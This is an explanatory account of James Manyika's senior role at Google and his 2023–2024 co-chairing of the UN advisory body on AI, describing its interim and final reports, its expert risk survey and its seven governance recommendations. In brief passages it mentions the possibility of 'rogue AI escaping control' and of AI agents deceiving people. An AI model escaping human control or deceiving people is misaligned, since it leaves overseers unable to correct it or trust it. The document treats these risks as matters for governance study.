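# James Manyika at Google and as co-chair of the UN advisory body on AI, 2022–2024

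## Manyika's move from McKinsey to Google, 2022 to 2023

James Manyika is a Zimbabwean-American technology executive who left the McKinsey Global Institute in January 2022 for a new senior post at Google. From October 2023 to September 2024 he also co-chaired, with Carme Artigas of Spain, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts who proposed how governments might govern AI together. A Google executive can direct staff and budgets, but the Advisory Body could only make recommendations. Decisions rest with the UN's 193 member states, which act mostly through the General Assembly, where each has one vote. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding on most matters outside the UN's budget and internal running. Governments had to agree to the international institutions that the Advisory Body proposed before these could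 be created.

### Before Google

In *Getting AI Right*, Manyika (2022) dates his serious interest in AI to 1989, when he worked on training a neural network as an undergraduate at the University of Zimbabwe. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He then took a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. He told Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled him for the Washington Post in August 2023, that neural networks were out of favour there and that his advisers warned him not to mention them. His thesis, on how a vehicle could use AI to manage the readings of its different sensors, helped him get a visiting post at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he contributed to the Pathfinder mission that landed a rover on Mars. Manyika had grown up under the white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, and he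 asked De Vynck to imagine what that government could have done with tools like facial recognition.

Manyika then spent about 26 years at the consulting firm McKinsey. For the last 13 he led its think tank, the McKinsey Global Institute, which publishes research on productivity, technology and labour markets. Its best-known work under him was on automation. Summarising that research and similar studies by others, Manyika wrote that economies gain more jobs than they lose over time, but that the transitions are the hard part because people have to change occupation or sector, learn new skills, and sometimes accept lower wages. He also gave the counterargument that this conclusion may rely too heavily on past patterns, because technology now changes faster than labour markets adapt and AI is moving into cognitive and creative tasks that earlier machines did not do.

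Manyika had also advised governments before. President Obama made him vice chair of the White House's Global Development Council, and two commerce secretaries put him on the Digital Economy Board and the National Innovation Board, according to *James Manyika* (2022), a biography from the Broad Institute, a research institute on whose board he sits. In April 2022, a few months after starting at Google, he joined the US National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had set up to advise the president. He served as its vice chair until April 2025, so he was both advising the US government and working as a Google executive throughout his year at the UN.

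### The post at Google

In January 2022, Google announced Manyika's appointment as senior vice president of technology and society, a new post reporting directly to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Consulting.us, in *McKinsey partner James Manyika joins Google as head of tech and society* (2022), distinguished the job from the more philanthropic "head of social impact" posts at other technology firms. Manyika would shape and share Google's views on the future of work, AI, the digital economy, computing infrastructure and sustainability. Google was then facing several antitrust lawsuits and criticism of how it treated its employees. AI ethics was a particular problem, as Google had fired the researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

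De Vynck described the job as part ambassador and part internal strategist. Manyika carried Google's message to academics, think tanks, journalists and officials, and he explained to Google's executives how their technology was affecting the outside world. At first, AI was only one part of the job. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, and politicians in many countries began asking what to do about both. Manyika and Kent Walker, who ran Google's lobbying and legal teams, met with them.

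His responsibilities grew on 20 April 2023, when Google merged its Google Brain team with DeepMind, the London AI lab it had bought in 2014. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told employees that Hassabis would run the merged unit and lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both that unit and Google Research. Manyika took over the rest of the research division, and his title included "research" for the first time. Google Research works on machine learning, algorithms, quantum computing and responsible AI, according to *James Manyika*, a biography from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. De Vynck adds climate, health care and privacy. Later biographies, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *James Manyika*, also put him in charge of Google Labs, which tests experimental AI products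 with the public. De Vynck does not mention Labs in his account of the April change, so Manyika may have taken it over later.

It is harder to establish which decisions were Manyika's own. He directed the programmes of Google Research, including its work on AI responsibility, while Hassabis was responsible for the frontier models, the systems that most arguments about catastrophic risk concern. On the day of the merger, Hassabis named Manyika, along with Pichai and Dean, as a partner in coordinating the work, in a message published by Google DeepMind (2023). This suggests that Manyika had a say in company-wide choices, but it does not show that he could veto any of them. When De Vynck asked about the speed of Google's launches, Manyika defended the company's judgement in general, saying that Bard ran on an older model that had had more training and tweaking, and that Google had held back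 a more powerful model that was still unproven.

### A conditional yes, and a slogan

*Getting AI Right* is probably the best guide to what Manyika thought before he had to represent an employer's position. It appeared in April 2022 as the introduction to an issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but he had developed the issue in 2020 and 2021, while still at McKinsey.

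The essay builds up to the question of whether AI is worth developing at all. One possible answer is to stop. Manyika dismisses this as unrealistic, given the money and strategic advantage at stake, the competition between companies and between countries, and the uses that people already have for the technology. His own answer is "a conditional yes". To find the conditions he borrows a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is 2050, and everyone agrees that AI has turned out hugely beneficial. What happened? Working backwards, he arrives at four groups of problems that somebody must have solved:

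- building AI that is capable enough to be useful and safe enough to earn public trust;
- pointing it at health, climate and science, in such a way that everyone benefits and not only the people and countries that lead in it;
- developing, using and governing it responsibly while companies and countries race each other;
- adapting institutions, and people's idea of themselves, to capable machines.

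In 2022, Manyika thought the world was failing the test because too much talent and money went into commercial uses of AI and too little into other uses. He also noted that his volume had not fully explored what AI means for countries that use it but don't lead in it, and he recalled the human cost of COVID-19 vaccines reaching poorer countries late.

He is less definite about the largest risks. He reports that some researchers think fears of losing control of AI are overblown, while others think the danger is distant but want research on it to begin now. He does not choose between them, but he does see "growing agreement" among leading researchers that the field should prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans at any problem. Manyika does not say how badly the four groups of problems would have to go before his conditional yes became a no, or who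 could call a halt.

Manyika, Dean, Hassabis, Pichai and Marian Croak, who led Google's work on responsible AI, signed Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. The Decoder, a German AI news site, found the timing more exciting than the content, because Google had been reluctant to offer its AI directly to consumers and now seemed ready to do so.

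The signatories argue that AI is a foundational technology that can help in almost every field, that Google's mission depends on it, and that "getting AI right" has to be a collective effort of companies, governments, researchers and users. They list nine kinds of risk, including systems that do not perform as intended, biased or false output, worse cybersecurity, damage to labour markets, and deployment "too early or with insufficient testing". The list does not include loss of control or extinction. They offer Google's 2018 AI Principles (which Google revised in 2025), testing and internal review as safeguards. They want regulation that encourages innovation, and they describe their own responsibility work as meant to shape innovation without slowing it down. This commitment is weaker than it looks, because it leaves unclear what happens when testing shows that a product needs another six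 months.

The same discussions produced the phrase "bold and responsible", which Google's executives repeated in interviews and financial reports. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had spent time at Google, told De Vynck that it "just sounds like a slogan". Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society objected that large technology companies were calling for regulation while shipping products with little oversight. Manyika conceded part of this at Google's developer conference in May 2023, where he spoke of "a natural tension" between the two words. He argued that a company can be bold in the long run only if it is responsible from the start.

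### Bengali and extinction

Manyika got into trouble for a remark on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which broadcast a long report on Google's AI on 16 April 2023. CBS News published the transcript as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023). Manyika was careful in most of the report. He explained that a chatbot predicts the next word, and he said flatly that such systems are not sentient. Then the correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that one Google program had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, which it was "not trained to know". Manyika then said that "with very few amounts of prompting in Bengali ..."

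The program was PaLM, the language model behind Bard, and its training data included Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team before the company fired her, pointed to Google's own paper on the model, BuzzFeed News reported. Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. The full training set had 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, questioned Manyika's statement, asking what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. She added that technology leaders make sensible regulation harder when they make their systems sound mysterious.

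A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never claimed to have kept Bengali out of the training data. PaLM had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions. Post said it picked up those abilities by itself. That is a real result, and the reply corrects Pelley's mistake, which Manyika had not explicitly made. It does not answer Bender's question, because Post offered no test for "all of Bengali". CBS also placed Manyika's sentence straight after Pelley's, so most viewers would have heard a Google executive confirming a false claim.

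Six weeks later Manyika signed a much starker document, the *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Its single sentence calls for making the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He is listed under "AI Scientists" with his new Google title. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Manyika confirmed his own that October in Foreign Affairs (2023), explaining that he had signed to highlight the precautionary principle. Hassabis and Croak also signed, so three of the five people behind Google's January letter, which listed nine risks and did not mention extinction, had endorsed the statement within about four months of that letter.

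### The productivity essay

The Foreign Affairs essay, "The Coming AI Economic Revolution", which Manyika wrote with Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, is mostly about growth. By their figures, US labour productivity grew 1.73 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.53 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic, while workforces were ageing and in some countries shrinking. Rich economies need a new source of productivity, and Manyika and Spence think generative AI could be it, because it works across many fields and anyone who can write a sentence can use it.

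Their best evidence is an April 2023 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a technology company that gave an AI assistant to some of its customer service agents. Those agents were 14 percent more productive on average than the agents without it, and the least experienced gained most. The study is good evidence about one kind of job, but their claims about the whole economy rest on forecasts, chiefly an estimate of more than $4 trillion a year from the McKinsey Global Institute, Manyika's old employer. They warn that such projections will probably exceed actual results in the near term.

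They write that market forces alone are unlikely to make AI raise productivity across the economy. Researchers would also have to aim for tools that extend what workers can do instead of copying them. Small firms and slow sectors such as health care would have to adopt the technology along with the leaders, and companies would have to reorganise work around it. Some workers, such as those in call centres, may need income support. The essay repeats McKinsey's earlier view on jobs and adds numbers: about a tenth of occupations will probably decline, about two-thirds will change as AI takes on some of their tasks, and total employment will stay roughly the same.

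The economist Syverson (2026) puts US productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the earlier rate, so the slowdown was real, though its size depends heavily on the measure. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI will raise productivity growth. This is cautious support for Manyika's view, and not wholly independent, since they thank him among those who helped them. He still held the same view of work in 2026, when he argued in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* that jobs are harder to automate than Silicon Valley often assumes and that the change will come more slowly than other AI companies predict.

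In their Foreign Affairs essay, Manyika and Spence argue that the most likely risk is that AI, without effective guidance, will widen existing economic gaps within and between countries. They consider this more likely than catastrophe or mass unemployment. This ranking is consistent with the extinction statement, since an improbable danger can still deserve priority, but it shows where Manyika expected most of the work to lie. They warn that emerging economies might get access slowly and unevenly, and that spreading the technology in the right way would take "new forms of international economic governance". The essay came out on 24 October 2023, two days before the UN Secretary-General launched the Advisory Body with Manyika as co-chair. He kept his job at Google, which raised a question about conflicts of interest.

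## The UN advisory body and its interim report, October to December 2023

In the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, published in 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a body that would advise him and the world's governments on AI. Its seats would go to states, UN agencies, "interested companies", universities and civil society groups. When the UN filled the seats in 2023, it instead looked for individuals who would serve in a personal capacity, so Manyika did not represent Google on the body.

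Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who had earlier chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons, was responsible for setting up the body. His office called for nominations in August 2023. Anyone could nominate an expert or themselves until the end of the month, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Gill said in an interview for TIME's *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI* that the public had submitted more than 1,600 names by 30 August. He then planned for up to 32 members. The body ended up with 39, from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

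The draft terms of reference already mentioned a new international agency for AI. Guterres had said in June that he would favour one inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not secretly building nuclear weapons. Aki Enkenberg, who led digital cooperation work at Finland's foreign ministry, called the clause a "hasty move" in TIME because nobody had checked whether existing UN bodies could do the work. Gill denied that the wording would bias the members. But he also called the UN's Summit of the Future, due in September 2024, "the right moment for this agency to be created", so Enkenberg's worry seems fair.

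Guterres launched the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked the members for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set themselves for 2030. Their work would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments hoped to adopt at the summit.

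### Terms of reference and money

The terms of reference, annexed to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provided for 38 members and a member-secretary (apparently Gill), two co-chairs, and an executive committee with someone from every stakeholder group. The members had a year, which Guterres could extend. They had to give him a high-level analysis of options by 31 December 2023 and a second report by 31 August 2024. The second report "may" give detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timelines of a new agency, so the members were free to decide against one. They also had to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". That instruction was awkward for a body considering a new agency, since any agency with real power would limit some of those prerogatives.

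Outside donors paid for the work because the UN's regular budget did not cover it. They were eleven national governments, the European Union, an organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund. No AI company was among them, nor was the United States or China. Several donor governments had people on the body, including the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, Singapore's chief AI officer and a German federal coordinator. Finland, whose official had complained about the agency clause, also contributed.

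### The co-chairs

The members first met on 27 October. Henshall (2023) wrote in TIME's *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that the co-chairs would be selected at that meeting. Five days later, ITWeb Africa's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* (2023) described Manyika as the UN's appointee. It is unclear how much say the other members had in the selection.

Carme Artigas was Spain's first secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. She joined the government in 2020 after several years in the private sector. She introduced Spain's national AI strategy, a plan for digital skills and a charter of digital rights, according to UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*. She therefore brought experience of making AI policy inside a government, whereas Manyika had only advised on it. She left office on 28 December, a week after the interim report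 came out.

Artigas and Manyika differed, at least in emphasis, about AI's worst dangers. Seven months after Manyika signed the statement on extinction, Artigas told UN News that the real existential risk was not an "Armageddon created by robots". She feared that people would go mad because they could no longer believe what they saw, heard or read. She also thought it "a little bit naive" to ask for a pause in AI research. Manyika had similarly dismissed stopping as unrealistic in his 2022 essay.

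### A Google executive in the chair

Five of the 39 members worked for technology companies, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023). Besides Manyika, they were Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; Mira Murati and Hiroaki Kitano, then the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony; and Nazneen Rajani of the AI company Hugging Face. Academics, officials and campaigners far outnumbered them. Abeba Birhane advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability, Nighat Dad ran a digital rights group in Pakistan, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded a centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk. Other members included two professors from China, a Franciscan friar, and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university.

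Some of the press focused first on the companies, as in Gizmodo's headline *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help*. A limited search of the coverage found nobody who objected to Manyika by name, as a member or as co-chair. Henshall reported that when the general question of impartiality came up at a background briefing the day before the launch, a senior UN official replied that it would "come about organically" once people with different interests sat around one table. At the launch, Guterres added that the members would serve in their personal capacity and that the group would work independently. He had made the argument from expertise earlier, writing in the 2020 roadmap that the UN had to involve companies from the beginning if it wanted realistic and effective decisions.

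None of these answers fully addresses the co-chair's position. Manyika served in a personal capacity, so he did not speak for Google and could not commit it to anything, but he still worked for a company that any new rules would affect. The body's broad membership is a better answer, because five members cannot outvote the other 34. However, a chair usually has more influence than a single vote, through the agenda and the drafting. The terms of reference contain no rule on declaring interests or sitting out a discussion.

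In the interim report, the members set a higher standard for others, writing that global AI institutions must earn trust, including by preventing conflicts of interest. They also described their own group as "in a way the start" of a permanent expert process, so that standard arguably applied to them too.

### The governance deficit

The UN AI Advisory Body released the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* on 21 December 2023, less than eight weeks after its members first met. The report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so a given sentence may not reflect Manyika's own view.

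Manyika's comment in the United Nations' press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), is entirely about benefits such as scientific progress, wider access to healthcare and faster progress on the SDGs. Artigas used hers to call for a global approach to governance that respects human rights. Manyika's wording closely follows the interim report's box on opportunities, whose examples include predicting the structure of proteins and controlling the plasma in fusion reactors. Google DeepMind is a leader in both. Perhaps Manyika contributed to that box, or perhaps Google had simply done much of the AI science worth citing.

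The interim report's central claim is that AI has a "global governance deficit". A small number of companies in an even smaller number of countries control most of the data, talent and computing power used to train and run AI models, while the harms are spread much more widely. National regulation usually applies only within a country's borders, but AI systems cross them. Governments and companies have produced many guidelines that use similar terms, such as fairness and transparency, but have not agreed on how to apply them or what would make anyone comply. The members conclude that in many countries AI companies and users are left to police themselves. The Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, has been largely missing from the discussion.

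The UN AI Advisory Body also worried about "missed uses", where too much caution keeps people from benefiting from AI. It gave the example of AI tutors, which might threaten children's privacy but could help the hundreds of millions of students who have no good teaching materials. More than 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, so rules for AI would do little for them without electricity and broadband.

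The members call a complete list of risks "a fool's errand". They sort risks by who or what is vulnerable, from individuals and groups up to the economy and ecosystems. Their one firm limit is that machines should not target and harm people autonomously. They mention loss of control only briefly, saying that they cannot rule out "rogue AI escaping control" and that experts disagree about whether and how to assess such a threat.

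The advisory body's evidence for the governance deficit is plausible but thin. The body compared nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules for AI services and President Biden's executive order, and looked at eleven institutions from other fields. The interim report does not give the results for each initiative, so readers cannot check which tasks nobody was doing.

### Five principles and seven functions

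The members propose five principles for AI governance: it should be inclusive, serve the public interest, develop in step with data governance, work through a network of institutions that all countries can support, and be based on the UN Charter, human rights law and the SDGs. The public interest principle is the most demanding. The members write that self-regulation is not enough and that states need to enforce binding norms consistently so that private interests do not prevail. This is stricter than the innovation-friendly regulation that Manyika and his Google colleagues had asked for in January. Any attempt by the company members to protect their employers from regulation had little effect on this principle.

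Most of the rest of the interim report describes seven governance functions that international institutions should perform. The advisory body arranged them by "institutional hardness". It did not define the term, which roughly means how much a function would constrain states and companies.

| Function, from softest to hardest | What it might involve | Model or starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess where AI is going | Expert reports about every six months | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC |
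| 2. Make national rules compatible and tie them to international norms | A global framework that UN members endorse | Existing UN agencies such as UNESCO |
| 3. Align standards and risk management | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes that governments were setting up |
| 4. Help people develop and use AI | Shared rules on data, testing and liability | International financial bodies |
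| 5. Share talent, data and compute | Common datasets and access to computing | The physics laboratory CERN |
| 6. Monitor risks and respond to emergencies | Reports of incidents | The IAEA and the World Health Organization |
| 7. Secure compliance with norms | Reporting by states, settlement of disputes, possibly binding law | UN human rights reviews and the World Trade Organization |

Function 1, the least binding, would have independent experts report on AI's capabilities, risks and likely direction, as the IPCC does for climate change. Companies would give the experts access to information, but nobody would have to act on the reports. The members thought the UN could set this up in six to twelve months, though they had not worked out the details. Under the heading "scientific assessment", their table describes a review of AI policies rather than of AI itself.

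Function 7 is at the other end. States might report on whether they and their companies were following agreed norms, in a process like the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. A forum like the World Trade Organization could help settle disputes, and inspectors might eventually verify that AI systems comply with international law. The members estimated three years for verification and enforcement. They were also much more cautious here than in their principles, writing only that they "cannot rule out" a need for binding rules at the global level. The two passages are compatible if most binding rules are national, but then rules would still largely end at the border, which is the deficit the members had diagnosed.

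The members called their method "form follows function". They argued that AI has too many uses and interested parties for the UN to copy any existing institution, so they should settle the tasks first and then ask who should do them. This also addressed Enkenberg's complaint, since a list of tasks lets people check whether existing agencies already cover them. The members probably had a political reason too. Russia had told the Security Council in July 2023 that it opposed supranational oversight of AI, and experts told TIME that an agency like the IAEA would need the US and China to let foreign inspectors into their most advanced labs. The members could agree on tasks without debating oversight and inspections in their first two months.

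The interim report is not quite as neutral about institutions as the advisory body's members claim. In explaining the fourth principle, they write that new coordinating and supervisory functions "should be entrusted to a new organizational structure". They do not say what kind of structure, but they had evidently decided that existing agencies were not enough.

### Criticism and feedback

The members invited comments until 31 March 2024. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor Kaye (2024) welcomed the members' attention to concentrated power and to the Global South, but found the principles too general to guide anyone. Under the principle on data, for example, governments should protect privacy while making personal data easier to use. Kaye asked what a regulator should do when it must choose between the two, which the interim report does not explain.

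He also asked why compatible rules would help if concentrated power is the problem. Such rules make regulation more predictable for multinational companies, but a country might be better off with its own. One possible reply is that a small country is unlikely to get a global company to follow rules that exist nowhere else, but the members did not make this argument explicitly.

Kaye found it puzzling that the interim report does not discuss competition policy, the most obvious tool against concentrated power. The omission was convenient for Google, which faced antitrust lawsuits. Kaye did not blame the members who worked for companies or mention Manyika, and outsiders cannot tell how the omission came about because there is no public record of the deliberations. He also complained, correctly, that the report does not mention the UN's own human rights office, which is a strange gap in a document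 that rests on human rights law. His criticism about the environment is a little unfair, since the members briefly raise AI's energy and water use in the first few pages.

In feedback written some time after 21 March 2024 on the UN AI Advisory Body's text, the US government called proposals for new UN panels, funds or processes premature. It wanted existing agencies to handle AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization for food security. It also asked the body's members to be more open about their work and to publish the analysis behind their recommendations.

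The best American argument was that the IPCC succeeded because climate scientists already agreed on a good deal, while AI researchers do not even agree on what counts as evidence about future systems. An AI panel would therefore reflect the intuitions of whichever experts the UN picked. This is a serious objection to the members' hope that regular assessments would "drive consensus", but it has less force against a panel that tells governments where researchers disagree and why.

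The Advisory Body says it consulted more than 2,000 people over five months, and it summarised their responses in its final report. Every group gave the strongest support to the principle on human rights and international law, so the members applied it to all of their recommendations. They also gave the UN human rights office a possible part in future talks, which partly met Kaye's criticism. Respondents largely accepted the seven functions but asked for more on data, and many wanted detailed plans for putting the principles into practice.

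According to the members, the feedback on the harder functions showed that states would first need to agree on treaty obligations, and that the case for international monitoring and enforcement of AI "was not yet made". Their summary also records that some respondents wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth", but it does not give the number of people on each side or show whether the doubts came mainly from governments, companies or academics. The members sided with the doubters when they decided what to recommend about an agency.

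## The final report and its seven recommendations, January to September 2024

The Advisory Body spent much of 2024 collecting reactions to its interim report. By its own count, it held 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on subjects such as children, agriculture and the future of work, with more than 500 participants. It received over 250 written submissions. The members met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore, held more than a hundred virtual discussions, and spoke with governments and other groups at more than 40 events. An annex lists 47 events and classes 15 as European and two as African. Several others were global, but the imbalance is awkward for a group that complained that poorer countries had too little say. On 2 May the members presented their work to the US National AI Advisory Committee, whose vice chair was Manyika.

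### The co-chairs' public case

In January 2024, Manyika wrote in a Fortune article, *Google's SVP of research, technology and society* (Manyika, 2024), that AI governance must be inclusive and "focused on the public interest", which are the first two principles of the interim report. He signed the article as a Google executive and mentioned his UN role only in passing, but he moved between Google's opinion research and the SDGs, so it is hard to tell in which role he was writing. He listed inaccuracy, bias, misuse, election misinformation and disruption to jobs as risks, but not extinction, although he had signed the statement about it the previous May.

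He met reporters as co-chair at Davos the same month, alongside Guterres and several other members. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, Manyika said there had been about 400 meetings since October, mostly among the members themselves. When a Financial Times reporter asked what they had disagreed about, he said members from the Global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried about being left out. He said members had also argued over whether to start with long-term or present risks, and whether to choose an institutional model straight away. The group soon settled both arguments, he said, and most members felt they could not "just do a copy and paste" of the IPCC or the IAEA.

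Manyika, himself a Google executive, also said the group thought companies' voluntary commitments were not enough. Another reporter asked whether all these consultations risked becoming a talking shop. Guterres answered that the UN had "no power and no money" and that member states would decide what happened next.

Artigas and Manyika made their fullest joint case in an opinion article published after the final report came out on 19 September. Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers, dates it to 23 September, and The Jordan Times ran it six days later as *Unlocking AI's potential for all* (2024). They compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and argued that experts' disagreement about where AI is heading "should not lead to inaction". They wanted governments to adopt rules that can change with the technology. They then went through the seven recommendations,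 beginning with the scientific panel.

### The risk survey

The members' main new evidence on risk was a survey that Gill's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. The United Nations' press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), called it "the most comprehensive AI horizon scanning exercise to date". In the survey, 348 experts in 68 countries rated how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

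The largest share of experts, 78%, were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation and impersonation. The next largest shares were for states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%), inequality caused by concentrated control of AI (74%) and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups (72%). Only two harms worried fewer than half of the experts: unintended autonomous action by AI systems and unintended interaction between AI systems, such as trading programs that crash a market. The first category covers loss of human control and deception by AI agents but not autonomous weapons.

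Gill's office built the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had attended the deep dives, and then added others whom the first respondents recommended. About a fifth of the respondents were American, and only 13 people came from Eastern Europe. The 78% therefore cannot represent the views of AI experts worldwide. People who take part in UN consultations on AI governance are probably more worried than their colleagues about the problems that governance is meant to solve. The survey also measured how concerned respondents were, not how likely they thought each harm was.

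The low figure for autonomous AI covers only an 18-month period, so an expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The survey is therefore weak evidence of how seriously experts took the long-term danger.

It is more useful for comparing groups, because the organisers tried to balance the sample by region and sex. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. Experts from outside the UN's Western group (western Europe, North America, Australia and a few others) were more concerned than Western experts about 12 of them. One of the largest gaps was on unintended autonomous action, where non-Western experts averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and Western experts averaged 2.95. That does not fit the common idea that loss of control is mainly a worry of rich countries.

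A second survey asked only about AI's possible benefits. Gill's office invited over 1,000 people and got about 120 replies. Of these, 46% thought AI would probably have a major positive effect on the SDGs in richer countries within three years, but only 21% of those who knew poorer countries well expected the same there. This supports the members' argument that poorer countries need help to benefit from AI. However, the survey closed on 21 August, ten days before the members' deadline, so it is unlikely to have shaped their recommendations.

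### Seven initiatives and 118 absent countries

The members also checked which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G20 each adopted in 2019; the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention; and declarations by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none.

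The first number is less striking than it sounds, because the seven countries are the members of the G7 and the list includes a G7 statement that no other country could have joined. The second number is more informative. The countries that had joined nothing included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

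The count also depends on which initiatives the members chose. They left out regional agreements and the UN's own work, such as a General Assembly resolution on AI that states had adopted unanimously in March 2024. If they had included that resolution, every country would have taken part in at least one initiative. The count is still decent evidence that the bodies doing most of the work outside the UN left out most of the world. The final report names the initiatives, so readers can check the count, unlike the comparison in the interim report.

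The members call this a representation gap. They also describe a coordination gap, because the many bodies working on AI have no reliable way to align their rules and research. This gap exists inside the UN too, where they found 29 documents specifically about AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding. The third gap is in implementation, since governments and companies make promises without the money, skills or follow-up to carry them out.

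### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would provide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | An annual report on AI | Representation and coordination |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Two UN meetings a year | Representation and coordination |
| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards | Coordination |
| 4. Capacity development network | Training, compute and data | Coordination and implementation |
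| 5. Global fund for AI | Money and donated resources | Coordination and implementation |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Principles and model contracts for training data | Coordination and implementation |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Staff to support the rest | All three |

The scientific panel would start with 30 to 50 unpaid experts, some nominated by governments and some self-nominated, for an initial three to five years. They would mostly summarise existing research. Their annual report would cover AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, and identify where scientists agree and where they need to do more work. This partly answers the American objection that AI researchers agree on too little for a panel like the IPCC. The experts would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs, and separate reports when new risks appeared.

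Governments would discuss the panel's findings at the policy dialogue, much as they use IPCC reports at the annual UN climate conferences. In one part of each meeting they would compare national approaches, and in another hear from companies and civil society. One of the two yearly meetings might concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments could also choose to report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The members thought it "impossible and undesirable" for the UN to govern every aspect of AI, because states' interests differ too much.

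The standards exchange addresses inconsistent AI standards, which businesses told the members raised their costs. The main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from three in 2018, but terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. The UN would keep a register and bring the standards bodies together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to look for gaps and debate definitions. It would not write any standards itself.

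Recommendation 4 was a capacity network, and recommendation 5 was a global fund that would help pay for it. The network would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally at least one or two in each region, where officials could learn about AI governance and local researchers could get access to data and spare computing time. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, but did not explain how they reached that figure. They had heard of one company in the Global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. The fund could not pay for many runs of that size, so the members had smaller models in mind, such as ones to train farmers in their own languages.

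Raising even the lower amount would be difficult. The final report cites the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which received $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the minimum the AI fund would need. Companies had given the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 since 2017. The members offer no evidence that technology companies would be more willing to donate computing time, though they might be, since it costs them less than it is worth to others and can win them users.

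The data framework would begin with talks led by a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which writes model laws. Governments and others would agree on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and contracts for sharing it. They might also promote data trusts, in which people pool their data and trustees decide who may train AI on it, under conditions the owners set. The framework would create no new legal rights over data, and its results would not need to be binding.

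Finally, a small AI office, staffed partly by people on loan from UN agencies, would report to the Secretary-General, advise him, and organise support for the other six proposals. It would do the coordination that the interim report had proposed for a new structure, but very little of the supervision. None of the seven recommendations would give the UN power to make a state or company do anything.

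### Why the members did not recommend an agency

Guterres and Gill had both spoken in favour of an agency in 2023, so the members' decision against one is good evidence that the terms of reference had not predetermined the outcome.

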